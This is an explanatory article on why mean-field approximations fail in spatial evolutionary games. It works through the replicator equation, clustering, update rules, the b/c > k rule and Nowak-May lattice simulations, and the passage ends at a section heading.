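# Why mean-field approximations fail in spatial evolutionary games, and how models with emergent payoffs differ

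## What does a mean-field approximation assume about an evolutionary game?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what other individuals do. Many of its best-known results rest on a mean-field approximation, which treats every individual as if it interacted with the average of the whole population rather than with particular neighbours. This suits a well-mixed population, in which any individual is equally likely to interact with any other. When organisms compete and reproduce close to where they were born, the population is not well mixed, and the approximation can wrongly predict which behaviour survives.

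### Games and payoffs

A game in this sense needs no conscious player. A strategy is a behaviour that an individual inherits or copies. A payoff is what the individual gains or loses in an interaction, and modellers translate it into reproductive success (fitness) or, in cultural settings, into the chance that others imitate the behaviour. With two strategies and interactions between pairs, four numbers describe the whole game. The payoff matrix sets them out, with a row for the individual's own strategy and a column for the partner's:

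| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R | S |
| **Defect** | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so a player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever its partner does, but two defectors each get less than two cooperators do. The donation game is the simplest version. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b > c, and a defector does nothing. So R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

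The conflict is milder in the snowdrift game. Two drivers are on opposite sides of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the snow takes effort c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets R = b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets S = b − c and the other gets T = b. If neither shovels, both get P = 0. As long as b exceeds c, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miȩkisz, 2018) discusses these two games alongside the stag hunt, where two hunters together can catch a stag worth 1 to each, but a hunter acting alone can count only on a hare worth a, with a below 1. There R = 1, S = 0 and T = P = a, and the best reply is to do whatever the partner does.

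### From payoffs to frequencies

Let x be the fraction of cooperators. If partners are a random sample of the population, a cooperator earns on average f_C = xR + (1 − x)S and a defector earns f_D = xT + (1 − x)P. Suppose that each type multiplies at a rate per head equal to its payoff. The numbers of cooperators and defectors then grow as dn_C/dt = f_C n_C and dn_D/dt = f_D n_D, and differentiating x = n_C/(n_C + n_D) gives

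dx/dt = x(f_C − f̄) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D is the population's average payoff. This is the replicator equation: a strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. The factor x(1 − x) is zero once a single strategy remains, so a lost strategy never comes back.

Hauert and Miȩkisz also derive the equation from imitation, without births. Each individual compares itself with a random other and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/2 + (ω/2) × (the other's payoff − its own), where ω is the strength of selection. Defectors become cooperators at a rate x(1 − x) times the probability that a defector copies a cooperator, and cooperators become defectors at a rate x(1 − x) times the probability that a cooperator copies a defector. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives ωx(1 − x)(f_C − f_D), which is the same equation at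 a different speed.

*Game theory and physics* (Hauert and Szabó, 2005) gives the average payoffs in the donation game as bx − c for a cooperator and bx for a defector. With b = 5, c = 1 and 10% cooperators, a cooperator earns 5 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.5 per interaction and a defector earns 0.5. With 90% cooperators, they earn 3.5 and 4.5. The gap is always c, because cooperators and defectors draw their partners from the same population and so receive the same average benefit. The benefit b therefore drops out of the equation, which becomes dx/dt = −cx(1 − x), and cooperation declines at every frequency. With c = 1, a population that starts with 99% cooperators is down to 1% after about 9.2 units of time, and its average payoff, (b − c)x, falls towards zero.

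Other payoffs lead elsewhere. In general

f_C − f_D = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P),

which is a straight line in x and so changes sign at most once between x = 0 and x = 1. Leaving aside ties, that allows four outcomes.

| Payoffs | What happens in a well-mixed population | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T > R and P > S | Defectors take over from any mixture | Donation game |
| R > T and S > P | Cooperators take over from any mixture | "Harmony" game |
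| T > R and S > P | The strategies coexist at x* | Snowdrift game |
| R > T and P > S | Bistability: cooperators win if they start above x*, defectors if cooperators start below it | Stag hunt |

The balance point is x* = (S − P)/(S − P + T − R). In the snowdrift game with b = 5 and c = 1, it is 8/9, so most drivers shovel. In the stag hunt it equals a, so the more a hare is worth, the more stag hunters a population needs at the start for stag hunting to spread. In their review for physicists, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth count three classes instead of four because they treat the two kinds of takeover as one.

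These results depend only on the differences R − T and S − P, so adding the same number to both payoffs in a column does not change them. Hauert and Miȩkisz caution that this does not generally hold for other dynamics or for structured populations.

### The assumption, stated exactly

The derivation used random mixing at one point only: it took the chance that a partner cooperates to be x, for cooperators and defectors alike. To see how much that involves, number the individuals (or the sites they occupy) from 1 to N and let s_i be the state of site i, either C or D. A full statistical description gives the probability of every possible arrangement of states. The mean-field approximation replaces that joint probability with a product of single-site probabilities,

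Pr(s_1, s_2, …, s_N) = p(s_1) p(s_2) … p(s_N),

with p(C) = x and p(D) = 1 − x at every site. Knowing the state of one site then gives no information about the state of the next. The single number x fixes the probability of every arrangement, which is why an equation for x alone can be a complete description.

Szabó and Fáth measure departures from independence between neighbouring sites with a quantity q. If x is the fraction of cooperators, two neighbouring sites both hold cooperators with probability x² + q and both hold defectors with probability (1 − x)² + q. Each of the two mixed arrangements has probability x(1 − x) − q. A positive q therefore means that players with the same strategy cluster together. The mean-field approximation sets q to zero. With 10% cooperators, q can in principle lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.09. At the lower limit no cooperator has a cooperating neighbour,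 and at the upper limit cooperators have only cooperating neighbours. Both populations have x = 0.1, so the replicator equation predicts the same change in x for both.

The approximation is appealing because the exact equations do not close. When individuals copy their neighbours, strategies change only where a cooperator borders a defector, so the change in x depends on the number of such pairs. That number depends on the arrangement of triples, which depends on still larger groups, and so on. Writing the frequency of each mixed pair as x(1 − x) makes the change in x depend only on x.

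On a grid where each site has four neighbours, a site's next state depends on a cross of five sites, made up of the site and its neighbours. *Stable oscillations of a predator-prey probabilistic cellular automaton* (2007) explains that the mean-field approximation replaces the joint probability of the five states with the product of five single-site probabilities, which removes all correlations within the cross. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) emphasises that the approximation also ignores the structure of the network. If every individual has four neighbours, the mean-field prediction is the same whether those neighbours are adjacent or scattered at random across the population.

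The replicator equation also assumes that random fluctuations are negligible. Szabó and Fáth derive the equation from individual random events by replacing the average of a product with the product of averages. That step is sound when the population is large enough for its composition to stay close to the mean. In a small population, a useful mutant can die out by chance, which the replicator equation can't represent even if mixing is perfect.

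### Where the approximation holds

Szabó and Fáth identify two situations in which mean-field behaviour appears as the population size N grows without limit. One is a complete graph, where everyone is linked to everyone else. In the other, each individual has only a few partners at a time but draws new ones at random at every step, so no correlation between partners can build up.

The error is easy to calculate for a finite complete graph. Individuals don't play against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its N − 1 partners than a defector does, as the formulas in *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) show. In the donation game, this increases the defectors' payoff advantage from c to c + b/(N − 1). With b = 5 and c = 1, the advantage is about 1.05 instead of 1 for 100 individuals, and the correction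 is negligible for 10,000.

Hauert and Miȩkisz examine random-matching models, in which individuals are placed on a new random network with k neighbours each at every step, play the game, and then one of them compares itself with a neighbour. Reshuffling the network removes spatial correlations, but the two individuals being compared have always just played each other, so a cooperator has just helped its rival. In the donation game, this raises the defectors' advantage from c to c + b/k, or from 1 to 2.25 when k = 4. In the snowdrift game with the same b and c, the balance point falls from 0.89 to 0.81. The usual replicator equation assumes that rivals do not meet in the game, so "well mixed" can refer to two different baselines, and whether a spatial model appears to help or hurt cooperators can depend on which one a modeller picks.

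Mean-field approximations are most likely to fail on fixed networks with few links. Betz and colleagues study a game in which each link has its own payoff matrix, which changes with the behaviour of the two individuals it joins. In a well-mixed population, this feedback can produce lasting oscillations, or bistability between full cooperation and full defection. Sparse networks can suppress both and settle at a steady intermediate level of cooperation. This difference is qualitative, and if the links between neighbours cause it, adjusting the rates in the mean-field equations for x would not remove it.

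### Islands

A natural repair is to divide the population into groups. Szöllősi and Derényi (2007), in *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations*, do this with a large number of local populations, or islands, of N individuals each. Their motivating example is bacteria living in the guts of mice that share a cage: cells compete within one mouse, and now and then some migrate to another. When an individual dies, either the offspring of a local individual or a migrant takes its place. Apart from random fluctuations, the composition x of an island changes in proportion to

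x(f_C − f̄) + μ(X − x),

where X is the average of x over all islands and μ sets the strength of migration. The first term is ordinary selection within the island, and the second pulls the island towards the global average.

X is the only input an island receives from outside. No island has neighbours, since all the others are equally close, and every island draws migrants from the same average pool. Szöllősi and Derényi state that they apply two mean-field approximations in succession, one among the individuals on an island and one among the islands.

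The model improves on the replicator equation by replacing the single number x with a distribution of island compositions. Because the compositions of small islands diverge by chance, cooperators can come to dominate globally, with a transition at a benefit-to-cost ratio that depends on island size. But the model still does not include distance, so a strategy cannot advance as a front from one island to the next, or exhaust one region while another stays untouched. Both can happen on the surface of a Petri dish, where each bacterium competes mainly with those beside it.

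### Lattices and random regular graphs

Models with real neighbourhoods place individuals on the sites of a network. The most common choice is a lattice, a regular grid on which individuals interact only with their nearest neighbours. On a square lattice, each individual usually has four neighbours, or eight if diagonal contacts count. Modellers generally join opposite edges so that no site lies on a border.

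In a random regular graph, every site has the same number of neighbours, k, but the links are otherwise random. By the estimates in Szabó and Fáth's review, a typical pair of sites among 10,000 is on the order of 100 steps apart on a square lattice and about seven steps apart on a random regular graph with k = 4. Short walks on a lattice also often lead back to the start, whereas a large random regular graph looks like a branching tree from any one site. Comparing the two shows which effects depend on spatial structure and which require only a limited set of contacts.

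Even a random regular graph is not a well-mixed population, because its links are permanent. An offspring that replaces a neighbour stays beside its parent, which builds up correlations that reshuffling would destroy.

### Update rules and weak selection

Payoffs alone do not determine how a population evolves. A model also needs an update rule, which specifies who is replaced, or who changes strategy, and whom they copy. Three are especially common:

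- **Imitation.** An individual compares its payoff with that of a random neighbour and may adopt the neighbour's strategy. Hauert and Szabó use the probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/K)), where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus the individual's own and K is the amount of noise.
- **Birth–death.** An individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. In a well-mixed population this is the Moran process of population genetics.
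- **Death–birth.** A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness.

Modellers must also decide whether all individuals update at once or one at a time, and on a lattice the two schemes can produce quite different patterns.

In a large well-mixed population, these choices have little effect. Imitation at a rate proportional to the payoff difference gives the replicator equation. The Moran process gives the same equation divided by the average payoff, which changes the speed of the dynamics but not the rest points. Whether birth or death comes first makes a difference of only about 1/N, where N is the population size.

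*Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs* (2024) recounts Ohtsuki and Nowak's 2006 result that strategy frequencies on a very large graph with k neighbours per site follow a replicator equation with a modified payoff matrix. The modification depends on whether the update rule is birth–death, death–birth or imitation. A claim that "spatial structure favours cooperation" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the update rule.

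Many mathematical results also assume weak selection, the limit in which payoffs change reproduction or imitation only slightly. Under the imitation rule above, an individual whose neighbour earns one unit more copies that neighbour almost every time when K = 0.1, but with probability only 0.5025 when K = 100. Weak selection simplifies the algebra because only terms proportional to the payoff difference need to be kept. Betz and colleagues use this simplification to recover the replicator equation from their imitation rule.

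Weak selection is a separate assumption from the mean-field one, since it limits the influence of payoffs and implies nothing about whether neighbours are independent. In an infinite well-mixed population with a fixed payoff matrix, stronger selection under this imitation rule speeds up change without reversing its direction. On a lattice, the weak-selection limit may not be exact. Hauert and Miȩkisz simulated the snowdrift game with a selection strength of only 0.01 and still found systematic deviations from the weak-selection formulas, which they attributed partly to the finite strength of selection and partly to the lattice itself.

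### What else the standard models hold fixed

Placing a game on a lattice removes the assumption of random mixing and usually leaves several others in place.

- **Two players.** Total payoff is a sum over separate pairwise encounters. When a whole group shares the result of its members' efforts, the payoff may not split into pairs at all. Stacey (2015), in *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, finds new effects from multiplayer games and nonlinear payoffs, and also from random changes in population.
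- **Constant population size.** In the Moran process and its relatives every birth comes with a death, so no strategy can make the population larger or drive it to extinction.
- **Fixed structure.** The sites and links are the same at the end of a run as at the beginning, whatever the individuals do.
- **Payoffs set by the modeller.** The benefit b and the cost c are parameters, chosen before the first individual reproduces.

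The last assumption is easy to overlook because it looks like part of the definition of a game, but ecological models can omit it. In the host–consumer model, for instance, hosts spread into empty sites, consumers spread into hosts and die, and any advantage or disadvantage of a consumer's behaviour can only emerge from many generations of births and deaths.

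## How does clustering change payoffs and competition?

When offspring settle beside their parents, cooperators have more cooperating neighbours than they would if placed at random, which raises their payoffs. But a cooperator also competes for space with the neighbours it helps, which can cancel the gain. The balance between these two effects depends on details that hardly matter in a well-mixed population, such as whether a death comes before a birth.

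### Like beside like

Let p be the overall share of cooperators (the x of the replicator equation), and let q(C|C) be the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates. The mean-field approximation sets q(C|C) equal to p. Local reproduction raises q(C|C) above p, and biologists call this excess "assortment".

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) calculated how strong the assortment becomes on a large random regular graph under weak selection. Because payoffs then barely affect who reproduces, the frequency of cooperators, p, changes slowly, while the mix of strategies among neighbours quickly reaches a balance. They could therefore hold p fixed and find when the number of neighbouring pairs of cooperators stops changing.

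Suppose that a defector dies and the offspring of a neighbouring cooperator fills the site. The newcomer forms one pair with its parent. The site has k − 1 other neighbours, and each of them cooperates with probability q(C|D), the chance that a defector's neighbour is a cooperator. The population therefore gains 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) cooperating pairs on average. In the opposite event, a cooperator dies and a defector's offspring takes its place. The parent is a defector and belonged to no cooperating pair, so the expected loss comes from the other neighbours alone and equals (k − 1)q(C|C). Without selection the two events are equally frequent, and gains match losses when

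q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

The two probabilities must also average out to the overall share, so p = p q(C|C) + (1 − p) q(C|D). Solving the two equations together gives

q(C|C) = p(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1) and q(C|D) = p(k − 2)/(k − 1).

The argument assumes that a site's neighbours are independent of one another once the site's state is known. This assumption works well on a large, tree-like random regular graph and less well on a lattice, where short loops connect the neighbours.

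With four neighbours per site, 10% cooperators, b = 5 and c = 1, clustering reverses the well-mixed ranking of the two strategies:

| | Well-mixed population | Random regular graph, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates | 0.1 | 0.067 |
| Cooperator's payoff per neighbour | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Defector's payoff per neighbour | 0.5 | 0.33 |

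The cooperators' advantage per neighbour is b/(k − 1) − c whatever their share of the population, p, because even when cooperators are rare, the few that remain are mostly close kin living side by side. As p approaches zero, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates, q(C|C), approaches 1/(k − 1), which is one third when k = 4.

The formula can be rewritten as q(C|C) = r + (1 − r)p with r = 1/(k − 1), as if each neighbour were a copy of the cooperator with probability r and a random draw from the population otherwise. In population genetics, this r is a measure of genetic relatedness. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in 1964, selection favours an altruistic act when rb > c. Here the rule would require b/c > k − 1, which is exactly the condition for cooperators to earn more than defectors on average.

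### Earning more without spreading

That condition turns out to be too weak. Under death–birth updating, Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation when

b/c > k.

The threshold is higher because an average over the whole population compares individuals that mostly never compete. Under death–birth updating, only the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it. Take a cooperator and a defector that both border the site. Its last occupant gave both the same payoff, so that payoff cancels out of the comparison. Of their other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator has (k − 1)q(C|C) cooperators on average and the defector has (k − 1)q(C|D). By the balance above, the difference is exactly one. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit b and loses c for each of its k neighbours, so its advantage is b − kc.

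With b = 5, c = 1 and k = 4, the cooperator in this contest has 1.2 cooperating neighbours besides the empty site. It receives 6 and gives up 4, which leaves 2. The defector has 0.2 such neighbours and receives 1, so the cooperator has the higher payoff.

At a lower benefit of 3.5, the two comparisons disagree. With 10% cooperators, a cooperator still earns more per neighbour than a defector across the population, 0.4 against 0.23. In the contest for an empty site, however, the cooperator earns 0.2 and the defector 0.7. Cooperators therefore decline despite earning more on average, as they do for any b/c between 3 and 4 on this graph.

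The full derivation follows p as it drifts and fluctuates. If fitness equals 1 − ω plus ω times the total payoff, where ω is the strength of selection, the expected change in p per death is

(ω/N) × [(k − 2)/(k − 1)] × p(1 − p)(b − kc).

This equation has the same form as the replicator equation for the donation game in a well-mixed population, with b − kc in place of −c. The factor (k − 2)/(k − 1) appears because clustering leaves fewer borders between cooperators and defectors, and strategies can change only at those borders. With k = 4, the factor slows the dynamics by a third.

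In a finite population without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over. A single mutant whose behaviour has no effect on fitness takes over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random, has a higher chance than that. For a large population and very weak selection, the cooperator's chance is about 1/N + (ω/2)(b − kc). With N = 1,000, ω = 0.0001 and the same b, c and k as in the first example, this is 0.105%, compared with 0.1% for the neutral mutant, so nearly all single cooperators die out even when selection favours cooperation.

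Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulating populations of 100 and 500 on rings, lattices, random regular graphs and two kinds of irregular network, with a million runs for each data point. The threshold was close to k, or to the average number of neighbours on irregular networks. It was always somewhat higher than the rule predicts, and the gap was widest in small populations and on irregular networks with ten neighbours per site.

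Population size explains part of the gap. Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived an exact weak-selection condition for networks so symmetric that any two sites could trade places without altering the pattern of links:

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

For k = 4, the threshold is 4.26 in a population of 100 and very nearly 4 in a population of 10,000. In one example, two linked rings of five sites with k = 3, the threshold is 6, double the 3 given by the simple rule. If N is no larger than 2k, no benefit is big enough, because almost everyone is then a neighbour or a neighbour's neighbour.

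### When birth comes before death

Under birth–death updating, fitness decides who reproduces but not which neighbour the offspring replaces. When selection is weak, the clustering is the same as before, because the same events create and destroy cooperating pairs just as often. Yet Ohtsuki and colleagues found that selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however large the benefit.

One strategy can replace the other only across a link between a cooperator and a defector, so these two neighbours are now the competitors. As before, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector among its other k − 1 neighbours, but the defector also has this cooperator as a neighbour, so their totals are equal. In the example with k = 4 and 10% cooperators, each has 1.2 cooperating neighbours on average and receives 6 when b = 5. The cooperator then loses 4 by cooperating,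 while the defector loses nothing. The benefit b cancels from the difference between their payoffs, as it does in a well-mixed population.

Taylor and colleagues show that, under birth–death updating on their symmetric networks, the net effect of cooperating is proportional to −b − c(N − 1), exactly as with random mixing, regardless of the pattern of links. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) extend this negative result to every starting arrangement in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, so cooperators fare no better even if they start out packed together.

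Hauert and Miȩkisz attribute the difference between death–birth and birth–death updating to whether competitors play each other. Two neighbours of an empty site usually have no link to each other, so a cooperator rarely helps its rival under death–birth updating, whereas it always does under birth–death updating. An imitation rule, in which a random individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness, falls between the two. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that this rule favours cooperation when b/c > k + 2. The individual's own payoff counts under this rule, and a defector on the edge of a cluster of cooperators earns too much to be likely to switch.

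All three rules let payoffs affect births or copying. Payoffs could affect survival instead, which gives four versions of the replacement process. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* compares them on networks where every site has the same total link weight. The results for a large regular graph are as follows.

| What happens first | What happens next | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|
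| A random individual dies | Its neighbours compete to reproduce into the gap | b/c > k |
| A random individual reproduces | Its neighbours compete to survive | b/c > k |
| Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce | The offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never |
| Less fit individuals are more likely to die | A random neighbour reproduces into the gap | Never |

In the two favourable cases, the neighbours of a single site compete with one another, and fitness decides the outcome. The effect of the order of birth and death therefore depends on whether helping makes neighbours more fertile or longer-lived. *Birth-death symmetry in the evolution of a social trait* (2010) derives the same symmetry by a different method, with fertility effects under one order behaving like survival effects under the other.

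Natural populations don't strictly follow either order. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, therefore studied a mixture in which each step follows the death–birth rule with probability δ and the birth–death rule otherwise. The cooperator's advantage is b − kc in death–birth steps and −kc in birth–death steps, so on average cooperation is favoured when b/c > k/δ. They conclude that only pure birth–death updating gives a qualitatively different outcome, and suggest that results which depend on it may not be robust. Cooperation can indeed be favoured whenever δ is above zero, but the threshold rises steeply as δ falls. With four neighbours, b/c must exceed 8 if half the steps are death–birth and 40 if a tenth are.

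### The cancellation result

*Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) showed that the effects of clustering and local competition on altruism cancel exactly in an infinite population divided into patches, with n breeding females on each. Hamilton had argued that limited dispersal, which he called viscosity, should promote altruism because it surrounds individuals with relatives. However, the relatives' extra offspring then compete with the altruist's own.

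In Taylor's model, an altruistic act costs the actor c offspring and produces b extra offspring, shared equally among all the females on the patch, including the actor. The mothers then die. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s or leaves for a distant one, and the offspring on each patch compete for the n breeding places. In the simplest, asexual case, the act changes the actor's inclusive fitness (the sum of all its effects on offspring numbers, each weighted by relatedness) by

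W = −c + bR − s²(b − c)R,

where R is the average relatedness of a female to offspring born on her patch. The first two terms are the usual cost and benefit. The last term accounts for competition. The b − c additional offspring stay at home with probability s and push out others, and those others are natives of the patch, related to the actor by R, again with probability s.

Dispersal also determines R. Two offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are related only if both of their mothers were born on the patch, which has probability s². So R = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n]s²R. Substituting this into the condition W > 0 removes both R and s, and leaves

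b/n > c.

b/n is the share of the benefit that returns to the actor, so the act spreads only if the actor gains from it directly, regardless of how many relatives are nearby.

For example, suppose there are four females per patch, b = 3 and c = 1. If 90% of offspring stay at home, relatedness R is 0.64, and cost and benefit alone would give a gain of 0.91. Competition subtracts 1.03, so W is −0.12. If only half stay, R falls to 0.31, competition is weaker, and W is −0.23. In both cases, W reaches zero at b = 4.

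Taylor's *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* extends the result to annual plants on a lattice, with one plant per site and seeds that fall on nearby sites. Helping neighbours again has no effect on the helper's inclusive fitness because, in Taylor's terms, genetic closeness and competitive closeness balance exactly.

Both papers also identify factors that upset this balance. One is room to expand, because extra offspring displace fewer relatives if the habitat can absorb them. Altruism then regains some of its advantage, although no place can keep expanding forever. Another is timing, because altruism can evolve even in the patch model if siblings help one another just before they disperse, when they are still among close kin but will soon compete elsewhere. A model with a constant population size and a single moment of interaction excludes both possibilities.

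### How far away the competition falls

Taylor's lattice of plants and the death–birth process both place individuals at fixed sites and let payoffs affect fertility, but only the death–birth process favours helping neighbours. *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous homogeneous populations* (Grafen and Archetti, 2008) explains the difference by identifying who loses out when the recipient of help has more offspring, since population size is constant. Under birth–death updating, the extra offspring replace the recipient's own neighbours, one of whom is the helper. Under death–birth updating, they fill empty sites that the offspring of those sites' other neighbours could have filled, and these neighbours live two steps from the recipient.

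The distance at which relatedness and competition cancel depends on how generations overlap. If individuals die one at a time, the two cancel when competition falls one step away. Competition falls at that distance under birth–death updating, but it falls further away under death–birth updating, which leaves a net gain from helping. If the whole population dies and reproduces at once, the two cancel at two steps, which is where the seeds in Taylor's model compete. Overlapping generations favour helping more because parents that survive beside their offspring make neighbours more alike than they are when the whole population is replaced at once. Grafen and Archetti stress that the order of birth and death cannot be biologically significant by itself.

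This also explains what k means in the simple rule, b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues noted that the rule resembles Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/k. *Cyclical Altruism* questions the analogy, arguing that the game's b and c are not the benefits and costs that inclusive fitness theory requires. Ordinary relatedness between neighbours on a large random regular graph is also 1/(k − 1), as shown above, rather than 1/k. *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) argues that Hamilton's rule still holds if relatedness is measured against the local competitors. With this correction, relatedness becomes 1/k. For k = 4, a helper's relatedness to a neighbour is 1/3, and its average relatedness to that neighbour's competitors is 1/6. Its average relatedness to its own competitors is 1/3, because a two-step walk leads back to the helper itself one time in four. The corrected relatedness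 is therefore (1/3 − 1/6)/(1 − 1/3), or 1/4.

### Any fixed network

Real contact networks are rarely regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact threshold for any network, including those with links of different strengths, under death–birth updating and weak selection.

Their method follows ancestry backwards. The occupant of a site descends from a parent on a neighbouring site, whose own parent lived next to that, and so on, so each lineage traces a random walk over the network. Two individuals share an ancestor at the point where their walks meet. The longer two walks take to meet, the more of the time the two individuals spend as different types. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for walks that start from the two ends of a random path of one, two or three steps. The critical ratio is

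(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

The formula compares a cooperator with a random individual two steps away, its typical rival for an empty site. The cooperator always bears the cost of cooperating, while the rival bears it only when it cooperates too, and t₂ measures how often it does not. Both receive benefits from their own neighbours, who are one step from the cooperator in its own case and three steps from it in the rival's, so t₃ − t₁ measures how much more the cooperator's neighbours cooperate than the rival's do.

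On a regular graph with 100 sites and k = 4, the three meeting times are 99, 98 and 122, counting each step by either walker. The second is the smallest because some two-step paths return to their starting site, where the walkers have already met. The ratio is 98/(122 − 99), or about 4.26, which matches Taylor and colleagues' formula. Irregular networks usually have no such simple formula, but their meeting times can be found by solving a set of linear equations, one for each pair of sites, and a computer can handle thousands of these equations.

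The number of neighbours matters less than the rule b/c > k suggests, because strong ties can outweigh weak ones. If every individual in a large population has five equal links, the threshold is 5. If each individual's link to one fixed partner is ten times as strong as its other four, the threshold falls to about 1.9. On a star, where one hub connects to everyone else, t₃ equals t₁, so no benefit is large enough. Joining the hubs of two large stars with a single link brings the threshold down to 2.5. Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 sites. In 71% of them, selection could favour cooperation if the benefit was large enough, and the threshold was always above the average number of neighbours. In the rest, the threshold was negative, so selection can favour spite (harming others at a cost to oneself) but not cooperation.

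The result also covers other two-player games. In the payoff notation of the prisoner's dilemma, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if σR + S > T + σP, where σ depends on the network and the update rule. In a large well-mixed population, σ is 1. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) reports that σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) on a large regular graph under death–birth updating. In the stag hunt with k = 4, this favours stag hunters as long as a hare is worth less than 5/8 of a successful hunter's share, compared with 1/2 in the well-mixed case.

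The formula is exact only in the limit of weak selection. Simulations on four types of irregular network agreed with it closely when cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5%, but no efficient general method can exist for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The formula also compares only the chances of eventual takeover, not the patterns that form along the way or how long the process takes. The random walks require a fixed network with every site occupied. If individuals leave gaps, move, or use up the places where they live, the paths of their ancestry change too.

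## Which predictions change when a game is played on a lattice?

Under strong selection, when payoffs largely determine which strategies spread, a lattice can help cooperators survive in a prisoner's dilemma, reduce their numbers in a snowdrift game, and lead to the same winning strategy in a stag hunt from very different starting mixtures. Harmony games change least, since cooperators take over on a lattice much as they do in a well-mixed population.

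### Survival in the prisoner's dilemma

Most later work on lattice games builds on *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, which Martin Nowak and Robert May published in 1992. Their players occupy a square lattice and play with their eight nearest neighbours, diagonals included. Mutual cooperation gives each player R = 1, a defector gets T against a cooperator, with T between 1 and 2, and the other two payoffs, S and P, are zero. Because S equals P, the game lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. After each round, every player adopts the strategy of whichever player has the highest total payoff among itself and its neighbours. This rule, known as unconditional imitation, involves no chance, and all players update at the same time.

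In a well-mixed population, defectors earn x(T − 1) more than cooperators, so cooperators die out at any T above 1. On the lattice, they persist over a wide range of T. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) ran the model 1,000 times for each value of T on a lattice of 10,000 sites, with half the players cooperating at the start. After about 100 rounds, cooperation was high for most values of T up to 1.55. It was 43% at T = 1.60, 21% at T = 1.65 and 0.02% at T = 1.67.

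The behaviour of a 3 × 3 block of cooperators surrounded by defectors changes at the same point. The central cooperator earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. A defector outside the block touches at most three cooperators, which earns it 3T. If T is below 5/3, this is less than 5, so the defector copies the cooperator beside it and the block grows. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the defector doesn't switch. The cooperators don't switch either, because each of them touches the central one, whose payoff of 8 exceeds 3T. A cooperator on the edge can therefore earn less than the defectors next to it and keep cooperating, as long as it has a more successful cooperator to copy.

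### Updating together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that this result depended on all players updating their strategies simultaneously, which organisms and people rarely do. Huberman and Glance repeated one of Nowak and May's simulations, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same intricate mixture of cooperators and defectors. When they updated players one at a time, defectors took over the whole lattice within about a hundred generations.

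The payoffs suggest why the timing matters. In this version players also play against themselves, which adds 1 to every cooperator's total. Suppose T = 1.9 and a straight front separates the two strategies. A cooperator on the front earns 6 and a defector facing it earns 5.7. If everyone updates together, the whole front row of defectors switches and the front advances in a straight line. If only one defector switches, the defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators and earn 7.6, while the cooperators behind it earn at most 7. The new cooperator then switches back at its next update. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 9.5, more than any cooperator can. When players update one at a time, defectors therefore still spread from corners, but cooperators can no longer advance along straight edges.

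Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that spatial structure helps cooperators in many other settings. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) later supported them on the narrow point of timing. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, they simulated a wide range of games with synchronous and asynchronous updating. With unconditional imitation, the order of updating mattered mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, a region that includes the game Huberman and Glance had chosen. With more gradual, probabilistic imitation, it hardly mattered.

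Huberman and Glance also tested an intermediate case, in which players update one at a time but respond to outdated scores. Longer delays led to more cooperation. Since an organism's reproductive success usually reflects past interactions as well as present ones, neither extreme is obviously the natural choice.

### Losses in the snowdrift game

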